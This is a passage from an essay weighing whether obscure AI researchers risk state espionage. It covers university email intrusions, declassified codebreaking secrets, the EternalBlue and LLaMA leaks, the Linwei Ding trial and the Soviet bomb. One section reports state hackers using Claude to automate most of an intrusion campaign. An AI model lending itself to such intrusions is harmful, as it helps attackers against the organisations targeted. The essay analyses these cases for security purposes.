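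Most of the search terms concerned defence and technology, and the operation's goals included AI, uncrewed vehicles, military operations in the Indo-Pacific and offensive hacking. One of the few medical terms was chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease that caused an outbreak in China's Guangdong province from July 2025. Google's team judged that the list matched China's strategic interests, which suggests that somebody had given the intruders requirements, much as the Soviet commission did. Several terms were misspelled, so a person probably maintained the list by hand.

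This operation mixed two kinds of spying. Targeted collection means spying on a chosen person or organisation, and the intruders chose the institution. Bulk collection means gathering large volumes of material and searching it afterwards. The email rule came close to that, since it searched everybody's messages and kept only the matches. The intruders needed staff and skill to get in, but searching one more person's email took almost no extra effort.

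A theorist at such an institution would attract attention even without a track record if they sent or received an email that mentioned a topic of interest to an agency, or exchanged email with an address on the list, which included members of defence and technology organisations. An agency might also copy a student's message to a well-known researcher even if it had no interest in the student.

Google's account shows that the intruders were looking for AI material, but not that they found any. According to *A hidden hand in the research lab* (2026), from RSOC, a security centre at the University of Texas at Austin, the stolen material covered medical research, defence topics and data on infectious diseases. The centre warned that even state agencies and community colleges were exposed if they shared research facilities or worked on public health studies with larger institutions, because intruders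 can use one compromised server to reach the wider network.

A researcher's institution can raise their risk a good deal. The unknown theorist in the earlier example had a one in a thousand chance of attracting an agency's attention. Suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance that intruders search the email of the theorist's university, and a 20 per cent chance that the theorist's messages match a term on their list. That adds a 1 per cent risk, ten times the original one. These numbers are invented too, but they show how the risk from an institution can be much larger than a person's own. The theorist could reduce it by keeping valuable ideas out of the university's email, but a stronger personal password would not help much, because the intruders would be using an administrator's account.

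Governments also openly choose people by their institution. In 2006 China set up Project 111 to recruit 1,000 foreign experts from the world's top 100 universities and research institutes, according to *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), by the American technology policy institute ITIF. Such a programme gives officials a reason to look at people because of where they work, even though recruiting is not theft. Soviet planners chose events in a similar way, listing at least 35 scientific conferences in advance as likely sources of useful information, so even a minor speaker at one of them would have been among Soviet collectors who had come for somebody else.

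### Attention that follows weak locks

It can be difficult to tell why a group became a target. Proofpoint's *One Email Closer to the Edge* describes an email campaign that began in May 2026 and targeted physics and engineering departments at major American and Canadian universities. The emails went mainly to administrators and professors in departments that either had ties to national security or studied astrophysics and particle physics. Proofpoint thought the senders were probably spies aligned with China.

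Proofpoint concluded that the attackers had probably chosen the departments for their vulnerable email software, after scouting for such systems. Every department ran an outdated version of the same software, with flaws that the attackers knew how to exploit. The attack worked if anyone opened the message, so the particular recipients, and any links they had to defence, may not have mattered. The attackers seem to have wanted the servers as a way into the university's network. Because the messages were generic, Proofpoint also suspected that there were many more targets than it could see.

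Both explanations may be true, since an attacker can list interesting universities and then try the easiest to break into. Either way, an astrophysicist with no defence work and no fame outside the field could have received one of these emails.

An attacker who scans for weak systems gets in first and finds out later what is there. Wentworth's argument omits this case because it assumes that an agency notices the research and then decides whether to steal it. When attackers scan this way, weak security raises both p(attention) and p(theft) in the expected-loss formula, so ordinary measures such as updating the mail server reduce both. The earlier worry that strong security might attract spies applies to measures that outsiders can notice and interpret as signs of a secret breakthrough, and an up-to-date mail server is not such a sign.

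### Flerov and the missing papers

Secrecy can alert outsiders to the research it is meant to hide. The most famous example is fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei. In April 1940 American and British physicists voluntarily stopped publishing on the subject, which had been one of the most exciting in physics. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who had recently helped to discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own, searched foreign journals for reactions to the discovery and found that papers on fission had disappeared altogether. He correctly concluded that the research had become secret, and said so in his letter to Stalin.

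It is unclear whether Stalin read the letter. Soviet intelligence had been receiving reports on Britain's bomb research since 1941, so the Soviet Union would have learned of the work without the letter. The story is better evidence that an expert can detect secrecy than that the secrecy caused the Soviet bomb programme.

Flerov noticed the silence because he worked in the field and was looking for replies to his own paper. An intelligence officer would probably have missed it. The signal was also unusually clear, because a whole group of leading physicists in several countries had gone quiet on a popular subject. One person's silence means much less, since researchers also stop publishing on a topic for ordinary reasons, such as a new job. If one in ten does so in any year, the odds of ten leading researchers all stopping independently in the same year are one in ten billion, so a reader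 will look for a common cause.

AI companies resemble the physicists more than the lone theorist does, because thousands of specialists can notice when a well-known laboratory stops describing its methods, and some of them advise governments. But unlike the physicists, a company may withhold its methods simply to stay ahead of rivals, so outsiders cannot tell from its silence which method matters. They could learn more if a company suddenly stopped publishing on one topic but continued on others.

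The half-serious remedy of continuing to publish papers with nothing useful in them works only if everyone who knows the secret takes part. In the fission case, German physicists had also gone quiet, and their silence could have alerted Flerov even if the British and Americans had filled their journals with dull papers.

### The falling cost of a spy's time

The most outdated part of Wentworth's premise is how much human work spying takes. In 2022, people had to carry out most of an intrusion and read most of what it produced, though computers had long helped with the searching. In 1985, American officials complained that electronic databases were helping Soviet collectors find useful documents more efficiently. AI can now do some of the breaking in as well.

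OpenAI found accounts that shared infrastructure with the SweetSpecter group and had used ChatGPT in 2024 to look up known software flaws, correct code and reword a fake job offer. OpenAI judged that the group had gained no abilities it could not have found elsewhere.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how attackers misused the company's model, Claude. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the company had high confidence that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. It used Claude to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work, from scouting the targets to gathering stolen data for removal.

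If human labour were the only limit, a team that had automated 80 to 90 per cent of its work could attack five to ten times as many targets. The state that could run five operations against AI targets could then run 25 to 50. This probably overestimates the attackers' capacity, because the steps that people still perform may be the slowest ones, and an agency must also find people to use what it steals. The 80 to 90 per cent figure comes from Anthropic alone, which could see what the group did with Anthropic's model but not everything else it did.

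Since then, AI has become a common tool for attackers of all kinds. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security, that attacks using AI had risen markedly since September 2026. The attackers combined freely available hacking software with cheap open models, or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers, which made their attacks faster, more persistent and less expensive. They were still exploiting old weaknesses, and the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked before.

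Three weeks earlier the agency had been more tentative. Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, expected a surge because AI could find and exploit long-tolerated flaws on a huge scale. At that point software companies were discovering far more flaws, but experts had not yet seen attackers exploit them at a matching rate. The later warning concerned a different measure, reported attacks that used AI. Neither measure separates states from criminals, so the British findings show that intrusions are getting easier, but not how many more of them spies now carry out.

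In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC says AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their work. A state's list of intelligence requirements may therefore stay much the same while its spies get further down it. This would matter most to groups that previously ranked just too low to be targeted, such as a university laboratory with one promising result, and little to OpenAI, which was already near the top.

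### Who reads the stolen notes

Wentworth thought that breaking in and "having a human examine" a theorist's work would be too expensive for an intelligence agency, but a language model can now do a first reading.

A theorist's notes might contain roughly 65,000 words. An expert reading 250 words a minute would need more than four hours to read them, which would cost over $400 at $100 an hour. A model would process the same notes as about 100,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), which would cost 30 cents at an assumed price of $3 per million tokens. To go through the notes of 10,000 theorists, an agency would pay about $3,000 for the model or more than $4 million for the experts.

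A model can also find documents that a keyword list would miss, because theorists often invent their own vocabulary. A search for "artificial intelligence" will miss a document that never uses the phrase, but a model can be instructed to find any argument that might lead to a cheaper way of training neural networks, whatever terms the author uses.

UNC6508 filtered a medical institution's email for technical subjects, using a word list that someone apparently typed in by hand. Anthropic caught a state group using a model to conduct intrusions and gather the results. No public case shows an agency using a model to judge stolen AI research and pick out the ideas worth developing. It is reasonable to infer that some agencies do, because models are widely available and would save so much work.

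A model that can read the notes cheaply may still judge them poorly. Most theory fails in practice, so most of the 10,000 sets of notes would be worthless to an agency. Suppose that ten of the 10,000 are valuable, and that the model correctly flags nine of them but also flags 1 per cent of the rest. The agency's experts would receive about 109 sets, of which 100 would be worthless. At $400 each, reading these would cost less than $50,000, compared with $4 million for all 10,000.

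Wentworth's first premise now holds only for targeted collection. A theorist with no important results, no listed contacts and no position at an institution of interest is still unlikely to be worth an operation of their own. But they have much less reason to assume that nobody will examine notes already collected along with a university's email, because examining them may now cost less than a dollar.

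Reputation and demonstrations attract spies, as OpenAI discovered, but the second premise is wrong that they are almost the only things that do. An agency can also obtain a researcher's work because of a topic on a government's list, a colleague's address or a neglected mail server. For theorists at large universities, in particular, obscurity is no longer a good reason to set p(attention) near zero. They have to rely more on the later steps of Wentworth's argument, about what the agency does with the work after obtaining it.

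## Why spies rarely publish what they steal, and how it gets out anyway

When an agency steals a theorist's notes, the damage depends partly on who else sees them. If Wentworth is right that groups that steal secrets seldom publish them, a theft adds only a few readers inside one government. The history of codebreaking and hacking, where agencies have done advanced technical work for decades, mostly supports him. But several secrets in that history reached many more people, even though the agency that first held them never published them.

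### What an agency loses by publishing

An agency that publishes a stolen technique gives it to every other country as well as its own. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power a language model needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A technique that halves the computing power needed therefore puts a laboratory roughly eight months of ordinary progress ahead of its rivals, but only until they have the technique too.

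Publishing also endangers the source. If only six people have read a document and it appears on a website, the victim has six suspects. An employee who has been passing papers to a foreign agency may go to prison. Hackers who publish what they steal risk losing their access. If the intruders who copied a medical institution's email had posted one of the messages online, the institution would probably have searched its mail system and found the forwarding rule.

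The victim will then fix whatever weakness the spies used, and other organisations with the same weakness may fix it too, which could end operations against targets unrelated to the original theft. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* counts both the operational secrets revealed and the labour that went into the attack among the losses from a disclosure.

An agency could avoid some of these losses by waiting a few years and publishing anonymously, but it would still have no reason to publish most technical research.

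### Mathematics that agencies kept to themselves

In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's agency for codes and electronic spying, wrote an internal paper arguing that two people could exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. Until then, the sender of a coded message had to get the key to the recipient by some safe route, such as a courier. Ellis had no practical method, but his colleague Clifford Cocks found one in 1973, and another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a second in 1974.

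GCHQ kept all of this secret. In 1976 two American researchers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published the idea, which they had reached independently, and a year later three researchers at MIT devised essentially the method Cocks had found. The idea became known as public-key cryptography and now protects online payments and much other internet traffic. GCHQ did not reveal its part until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. The mathematics had been public for about 20 years by then, so the agency seems to have kept quiet largely out of habit.

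The NSA kept a code-breaking method secret for at least 15 years. In this method, called differential cryptanalysis, an attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the difference affects the output, which can reveal the key. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two Israeli cryptographers, published the method around 1990. They noticed that the American government's standard cipher, which IBM had designed in the 1970s, resisted it surprisingly well. In 1994, Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained that IBM's team had known about the attack by 1974 and had strengthened the cipher against it. The team kept quiet after talking to the NSA, which did not want to lose an advantage over other countries.

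These agencies were keeping their own discoveries secret, and the incentives are somewhat different for stolen ideas. An agency controls every copy of what it discovers, but the victim of a theft may publish the same idea next month, so the agency gains less by keeping a stolen idea secret. However, publishing it could expose the agency's source. On balance, an agency probably has at least as much reason to stay silent about what it steals as about what it discovers.

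Outsiders reached both discoveries without any leak, after about six years in Ellis's case and at least 15 for differential cryptanalysis. An agency's silence therefore delays the spread of an idea only until somebody else thinks of it.

### How long a software flaw stays secret

Figures on how long technical secrets last are easier to find for software flaws than for mathematics. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw for which nobody has publicly released a fix, so it is valuable to attackers while it stays secret. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 such flaws, along with the code for exploiting them, that a private group of researchers had collected between 2002 and 2016. More than half were still unknown to the public.

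The flaws lasted 6.9 years on average after discovery. About a quarter lasted a year and a half or less, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. Nothing about a flaw, such as its type or the software it affected, indicated whether it would last. Ablon and Bogart also estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7 per cent of a given stockpile each year, so an agency with 100 flaws would lose about six.

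The researchers typically needed only 22 days to turn a flaw into a working attack, so whoever held the attack could hope to use it for years. The American government has a formal procedure for deciding whether to report a flaw so that the software's maker can fix it. Lawfare argued that if flaws last long enough and outsiders seldom find them, officials following this procedure in good faith would rarely vote to report one from the NSA's stockpile.

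AI insights probably do not stay secret as long as software flaws. Software contains many flaws, and two people searching the same program may well find different ones. AI laboratories are more likely to reach the same answer because they are all trying to make the same few things cheaper and better. The study is better evidence that owners of a valuable technical secret can keep quiet for years than that an AI technique would stay secret for seven years.

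### The same weapons, kept quiet and then published

An agency that stores a secret can also have it stolen. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers offered a collection of hacking tools for auction online. The tools came from a team that security researchers called the Equation Group and widely believed to be part of the NSA. Few people bid, and in April 2017 the Shadow Brokers released a large batch for free. It included EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the NSA had reportedly used for more than five years.

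Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, reportedly after the NSA warned it, but many organisations had not installed it. In May a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread from computer to computer, locking people's files and demanding a ransom. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals across England. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were.

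The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that Buckeye, a hacking group that other researchers had linked to Chinese intelligence, was using versions of Equation Group tools by March 2016, more than a year before the free release. Symantec thought Buckeye might have rebuilt them after observing an NSA attack, in which case it would not have needed to break into the agency.

As Wentworth would expect, Buckeye told nobody about the tools and used them against a small number of targets in places such as Belgium, Hong Kong and Vietnam. WannaCry came within weeks of the tools' public release. The comparison is imperfect because Buckeye and WannaCry's creators used somewhat different tools for different purposes, but it illustrates how much less damage a secret can do while only another spy agency has it.

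Hacking tools can also spread through several groups without anybody publishing them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) followed one kit for breaking into iPhones during 2025. A customer of a surveillance software company was using it at the start of the year. By the summer, a suspected Russian espionage group was using it against Ukrainians, and by the end of the year criminals operating from China were using it on a large scale to steal money. Google's team could not tell how the kit passed between them, but suspected an active market in second-hand exploits.

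Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* describes American sanctions in February 2026 against Operation Zero, a Russian broker whose network the United States accused of stealing and reselling secret American hacking tools. A broker wants to avoid publication because it would destroy the value of its stock, but unlike an agency, it may gain by selling the same tool to several customers.

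Every additional holder of a secret is another possible source of a leak. Suppose three agencies each hold a copy of a stolen model, and each has a 2 per cent chance of losing control of it in any year. Over five years, the chance of at least one leak is about 26 per cent. The 2 per cent is invented, but a figure of zero would be hard to defend after the NSA lost its own tools.

The effects of a leak depend on what the file contains. EternalBlue was finished software that others could use immediately, and stolen model weights would be similarly usable by anyone with enough hardware. A theorist's notes in the same archive would be much less useful, and most readers would ignore them.

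### When exposure is the purpose

Intelligence agencies do sometimes publish what they steal, usually to hurt the victim. In November 2014 hackers wiped computers at the film studio Sony Pictures and leaked unreleased films, employees' salaries and executives' private emails. The FBI blamed North Korea, which had objected to *The Interview*, a Sony comedy about a plot to kill the country's leader. North Korea denied responsibility. In 2016 Russian military intelligence stole emails from the Democratic National Committee, which runs the American Democratic Party, and passed them to the website WikiLeaks. WikiLeaks published nearly 20,000 of them three days before the party's convention, and the committee's chair resigned.

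In these hack-and-leak operations, the usual reasons for keeping stolen material secret mattered little. Sony's emails had no technical value to North Korea, so it lost nothing by sharing them. The hackers had also revealed themselves by wiping the computers, so they could no longer stay in the network unnoticed. The Russians tried to protect themselves by publishing through invented identities as well as WikiLeaks.

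Dry technical research would seldom serve this purpose, because few people would read it or be shocked by it. Private emails might serve it better, as the 2009 theft of files from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia suggests. An unidentified hacker released more than 1,000 of the unit's emails, along with data and computer code, shortly before a United Nations climate summit. The row was mainly about remarks in the emails, which critics read as admissions of manipulation, though later inquiries cleared the scientists of dishonesty.

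An agency that wanted to discredit an AI company could cause a similar row by publishing internal tests in which a model behaved dangerously, or messages in which staff dismissed the results. It would have little reason to publish the company's training recipe. But the recipe could still get out if the agency dumped everything it had stolen, as Sony's attackers did with films and salary data.

A state might also publish a stolen technique to destroy a competitor's lead. This would make most sense for a state with no serious AI industry, which could not use the technique and would lose little by giving it away. A state in third place would have to weigh the damage to the leader against the help to the state in second place, and would usually do better to keep the technique for its own laboratories.

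### Secrets stolen for companies

A state that passes stolen secrets to its own industry gets most of the benefit of the theft without the drawbacks of publishing. The Soviet system was designed to do this, and sent Western documents to the factories that had asked for them. A document could reach hundreds of Soviet engineers without being published.

American prosecutors have accused China of something similar. In 2014 they charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies in nuclear power, metals and solar energy to help Chinese competitors. According to the indictment, one officer stole pipe designs from the reactor builder Westinghouse while the company was building power stations with a Chinese state-owned firm. China denied the charges, and none of the five has stood trial. In 2015 the two governments agreed not to steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial advantage,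 but prosecutors later accused hackers working with Chinese intelligence of continuing to do so.

The United States says its agencies do not steal foreign companies' secrets to give American firms an advantage. Even if that is true, it would be limited comfort to a Chinese AI laboratory, because the policy allows spying for national security and AI is easy to describe as a national security issue.

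Economic espionage charges are hard to prove in court. In July 2026 the Department of Justice dropped a 15-year-old case against Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company, and three of its subsidiaries. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case—With Prejudice* notes that prosecutors asked for a dismissal that prevents them from bringing the charges again.

Sometimes the thief wants to start a business. The Department of Justice's *Fiber Laser Expert Convicted by Federal Jury of Economic Espionage* describes Ji Wang, a specialist in New York State who stole defence research from his employer. Prosecutors said he hoped to use it to start a company in China and make money for himself. A jury convicted him of economic espionage as well as theft, so a person can commit economic espionage mainly for private profit.

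### What Linwei Ding took from Google

The best-documented theft of AI secrets also involved a would-be founder, Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied text from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents, an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

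The trade secrets concerned the hardware and software used to train AI models, not the models themselves. They covered the design of Google's own AI chips, the software that lets thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer, and the network cards that connect them. In RAND's terms, some of this might count as algorithmic insight, but much of it was hardware design.

Soon after he began copying, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. By early 2023 he was setting up his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Late that year he applied to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai and wrote that he wanted to help China match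 the rest of the world in computing power. In December, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury found Ding guilty on 14 counts, seven of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. An FBI official called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI. For the espionage counts, prosecutors had to prove that Ding intended or knew that his theft would benefit the Chinese government or a body it controlled. They argued that he meant to help two state-controlled organisations, one by working on an AI supercomputer and the other by developing chips.

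The judge, Vince Chhabria, was not convinced, mainly because of the dates. Ding had finished uploading the files in April 2023, but the evidence that he wanted to work with state bodies came from that September and October. Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to infer from this evidence what Ding had intended while uploading the files. Prosecutors replied that Ding had planned from the start to make his company succeed through partnerships with the state. They also pointed to the download in December, after his contacts with the state bodies, but Chhabria said they had never argued to the jury that the download was a theft.

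On 20 August 2026 the judge overturned all seven of Ding's espionage convictions but let the seven theft convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). His ruling called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. He later sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026).

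The Department of Justice is appealing against the acquittals, and in October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on the start-up programme that had invested in it and on three related entities, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). China's government objected and denied that its progress in AI had anything to do with stolen secrets.

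Ding's theft convictions stand after the ruling, but prosecutors have not proved that he stole the secrets for the Chinese state. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* points out that a commercial recipient in China is not the Chinese government. So the case isn't an example of an agency stealing AI research and giving it to a company. If anything, Ding offered his services to the state after he had the files.

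The difference matters less to Google than it did in court, because a foreign start-up with the designs of its chips is a potential competitor whether or not an intelligence officer was involved. It is less clear how much Zhisuan could have done with the designs. In closing arguments, Ding's lawyer told the jury there was no evidence that Ding had meant to use the documents for his company or for the government, and that for months he "apparently intended to do stuff that he never actually did" (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, 2026).

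### Thieves who want an audience

Other thieves are much more likely than spies to publish what they steal. In February 2023, Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a link on the web forum 4chan that let anyone download them. A week after that, a programmer released software that could run the smallest model on a laptop.

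Nobody has publicly identified the person who leaked LLaMA. The leaker lacked an agency's reasons for silence, having no spying operation to protect and no laboratory that would benefit from being the only one with the weights. Because Meta had given many researchers access, the leaker also had a good chance of staying anonymous. The leak did Meta little lasting harm, and that July the company released the next version for almost anyone to download. A company that depended on selling access to its model would have suffered far more.

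Extortionists publish some of what they steal, because a threat to release files works only if they sometimes carry it out. In 2022 a gang called Lapsus$ stole data from the chipmaker Nvidia and demanded changes to its products. When Nvidia did not comply, the gang released some of the files, which reportedly included source code for software that uses AI to sharpen the images in video games. The material was dry and technical, but the gang released it because it was valuable to Nvidia.

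Journalists publish selectively. Reporters who received the NSA documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 published a great deal about whom the agency was watching, but held back some of the technical details. A reporter with an AI laboratory's files would probably look for evidence of wrongdoing and have little interest in a more efficient way to train a model. But the insider who supplied the files might post all of them.

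Defences well short of SL4 should stop most hobbyists, criminal gangs and lone insiders, so a research group that mainly fears publication can do a lot to prevent it without defending against an intelligence agency. LLaMA's weights leaked because Meta had given them to many people outside the company.

### Kept from the public, shared with a rival

In the expected-loss formula, p(spread) covers both the risk that stolen research becomes public and the risk that the thief passes it privately to laboratories and companies in its own country. These risks need separating because Wentworth's premise is a good guide to the first but is no reason to think the second is unlikely.

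Suppose a company would lose $1 billion if a secret technique became public and $400 million if a single foreign competitor obtained it. Suppose also that if an agency steals the technique, there is a 2 per cent chance that it becomes public and a 50 per cent chance that the agency passes it to the competitor. The expected loss is then $20 million from publication and $200 million from the private transfer. These figures are invented, but the expected loss from the private transfer would still be larger unless the agency were very unlikely to share the technique with industry.

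Wentworth is concerned about an AI that nobody can control, and for that harm it is less clear whether publication or a private transfer would be worse. Publication would give the research to thousands of people, most of whom could do nothing with it. A private transfer might reach only a few dozen engineers, but they would have computers, money and orders to make it work. A theorist can take some comfort from an agency not publishing the research if those engineers would still need years of work, but much less if they could use the notes at once.

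A private transfer can also lead to publication later, even if the agency itself publishes nothing. If a state gave a stolen technique to a company that releases its models' weights, as Alibaba and DeepSeek often do, the company might build the technique into a model, perhaps without its engineers knowing where it came from. Outsiders might then learn the technique from the weights or from the company's description of its methods.

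An agency's secrecy about what it steals protects a researcher fairly well against strangers who might build on the work. It doesn't protect against the state's own laboratories or companies that the state wants to help.

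## What a state can do with stolen AI research

Engineers who receive a stolen technique still have to build something with it. Wentworth's second condition, that the research would immediately give an adversary very large gains, depends on how much work this takes. Stolen model weights take much less work to use than stolen ideas, and some thieves are far better able to do that work than others.

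### Weights work at once, but insights last longer

A thief who has a model's weights can use the model without further research. The trillion-weight model described earlier, at two terabytes, would fit in the memory of two servers with eight 141-gigabyte chips each. An agency could run one copy on that hardware and use it to find software flaws or sort intercepted email. It would not need the many thousands of chips required to serve millions of customers. If the model is powerful enough to be dangerous, its weights meet Wentworth's second condition almost by definition.

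Stolen weights lose value as newer models appear. A stolen insight can stay useful for longer, because the thief can apply it to successive models and adapt it to different hardware. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this a "generative advantage" and consider some insights more valuable, in certain respects, than any single model. But the thief needs computing power, data and good engineers to benefit from an insight. A state without them could pass it to someone better equipped, or use it to fix one weakness. A state with skilled hackers but few AI engineers would therefore usually prefer the weights. A state with its own leading laboratories could use both.

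An insight stops giving an advantage once others discover it independently, which limits what a thief can gain. Suppose a foreign laboratory would have found a technique on its own in nine months, but needs six months to get a stolen version working. The theft puts it three months ahead. If it needed a year instead, the theft would save it no time.

The RAND team uses reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example of how valuable research insights can be. An adversary that stole the core techniques before they were published could have made every language model it trained afterwards much more useful, even without stealing a finished model, and the advantage would have compounded.

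The history of reinforcement learning from human feedback suggests that a state may gain little by stealing a research idea early. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the method in 2017, when they were using it to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. Language models were then too weak for it to matter much. ChatGPT, which made the method famous, appeared more than five years later, and anyone could read the paper in the meantime. Stealing the idea in 2016 would have given a state a year's head start on a method that nobody could yet exploit. It would have gained much more by stealing OpenAI's notes on applying the method to large language models in early 2022, because most of the gap between theory and practice had closed by then.

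### How much time spies saved the Soviet bomb

Historians have studied the Soviet atomic bomb project more closely than any other case of a state using stolen research. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist working on the American atomic bomb, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, a month before its first test. A second spy supplied the same design, which reassured Soviet officials that Fuchs's information was not a trick. The Soviet Union tested a copy in August 1949.

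Estimates of the time that espionage saved the Soviet atomic programme range from almost nothing to about three years. An early estimate, in *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), was that four men had advanced the programme by at least 18 months. The staff of the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy compiled the report and reached this figure by judgement, without a calculation. One of the four, Bruno Pontecorvo, had fled to the Soviet Union in 1950, and the staff counted everything he knew as lost, although they could not show that he had passed on any secrets before he fled.

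David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet project, estimated that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying, which implies that spying saved them two or three years. Another historian, Michael Gordin, thinks it is unclear whether spying saved any time, because the scientists checked the stolen data so laboriously, but he accepts that the data greatly reduced their uncertainty.

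Even with the design, the Soviet Union took four years to build a bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Much of that time went into getting materials and building factories. By 1951, more than 600,000 people were working on the project in some way, at least half of them mining or prospecting for uranium, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). In August 1945 the Soviet leadership did not know where its uranium would come from. Soviet scientists searching occupied Germany found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a small town, and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, reportedly said it saved them a year in building their first reactor. That one find may have saved nearly as much time as the congressional staff's minimum estimate for all the spying.

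The Soviet project got less from stolen theory than from the stolen design. In the autumn of 1941 an agent in London passed on a secret British report, which concluded that a bomb would need only about 25 pounds of enriched uranium. The Soviet government did nothing with it for about a year. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Two Soviet physicists had already calculated a similar quantity, ten kilograms (22 pounds), using an openly published article by a physicist in Britain. But when Kurchatov finally read the report, he wrote that a bomb was much more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought.

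A public demonstration changed the scale of the project. In May 1945 Kurchatov and Beria were asking for about 400 more people. After the Americans destroyed Hiroshima in August, Stalin ordered a crash programme and told Kurchatov to spare no expense. The engineers Wentworth describes similarly wait for a flashy demo before they take an idea seriously.

Saving 18 months would matter more in AI than it did in nuclear physics. At the pace given earlier, algorithmic progress roughly triples the effective computing power of leading models each year, and the RAND team cites an estimate that developers have also increased actual computing power about fivefold a year. Together these make a fifteenfold gain each year, or nearly sixtyfold over 18 months. An adversary that saved that much time would gain a great deal, even if doing so took years of work. Wentworth's second condition requires gains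 that are both large and immediate, but the Soviet case suggests that large gains can come slowly.

### What the documents leave out

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that the copy took so long because much of what bomb designers know is tacit, meaning it has never been put into words or diagrams. Similarly, most people who can ride a bicycle could not write instructions that would teach somebody else. Soviet engineers learned from Fuchs's papers what the bomb looked like, but they had to develop the skills to build it themselves. In their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi add that Britain's attempt to copy the American bomb also took longer than the original project, although several British scientists had worked on the American one.

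Dennis's article in the CIA's journal, *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, gives two further examples. In 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California. Its designers had access to everything the first laboratory had written down, but their first two tests failed, and one explosion was too weak to knock over the tower that held the device. Pakistan reportedly received bomb blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two weapons from China in 1982, but this seems to have done little to speed up its programme. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme, but will make it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer.

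These cases are weaker evidence than they seem. The Livermore designers were trying new materials and designs, so they might have failed even with help from experienced colleagues. The account of Pakistan rests on news reports. Nobody can say how much of the Soviet delay came from missing skills, because the country was also short of uranium and recovering from a devastating war.

AI research also depends on tacit knowledge. Engineers who run large training jobs learn which warning signs to ignore and which mean that weeks of computing are about to go to waste. They also know which promising ideas failed, and hardly anyone publishes those failures. A spy who copies a training recipe gets little of this knowledge. But companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have trained strong models of their own, so their engineers already have most of these skills. A stolen recipe would be more useful to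 them than to a country starting from nothing, just as the American bomb design was useful to the Soviet Union because it already had excellent physicists.

Tacit knowledge also becomes easier to obtain as a field matures. Dennis describes how the standard method for copying DNA once depended on a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory, but now a laboratory can buy a machine that does the job. Similarly, free software now handles many AI tasks that once needed a specialist.

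### Copying a fighter aircraft

The strongest case that imitation is getting harder comes from the study of weapons. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) dispute the common view that latecomers can catch up cheaply by borrowing from the leader. Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's Dreadnought before the First World War, but a century later China was struggling to produce fighter aircraft as good as America's, even though it had obtained many of the F-35's plans.

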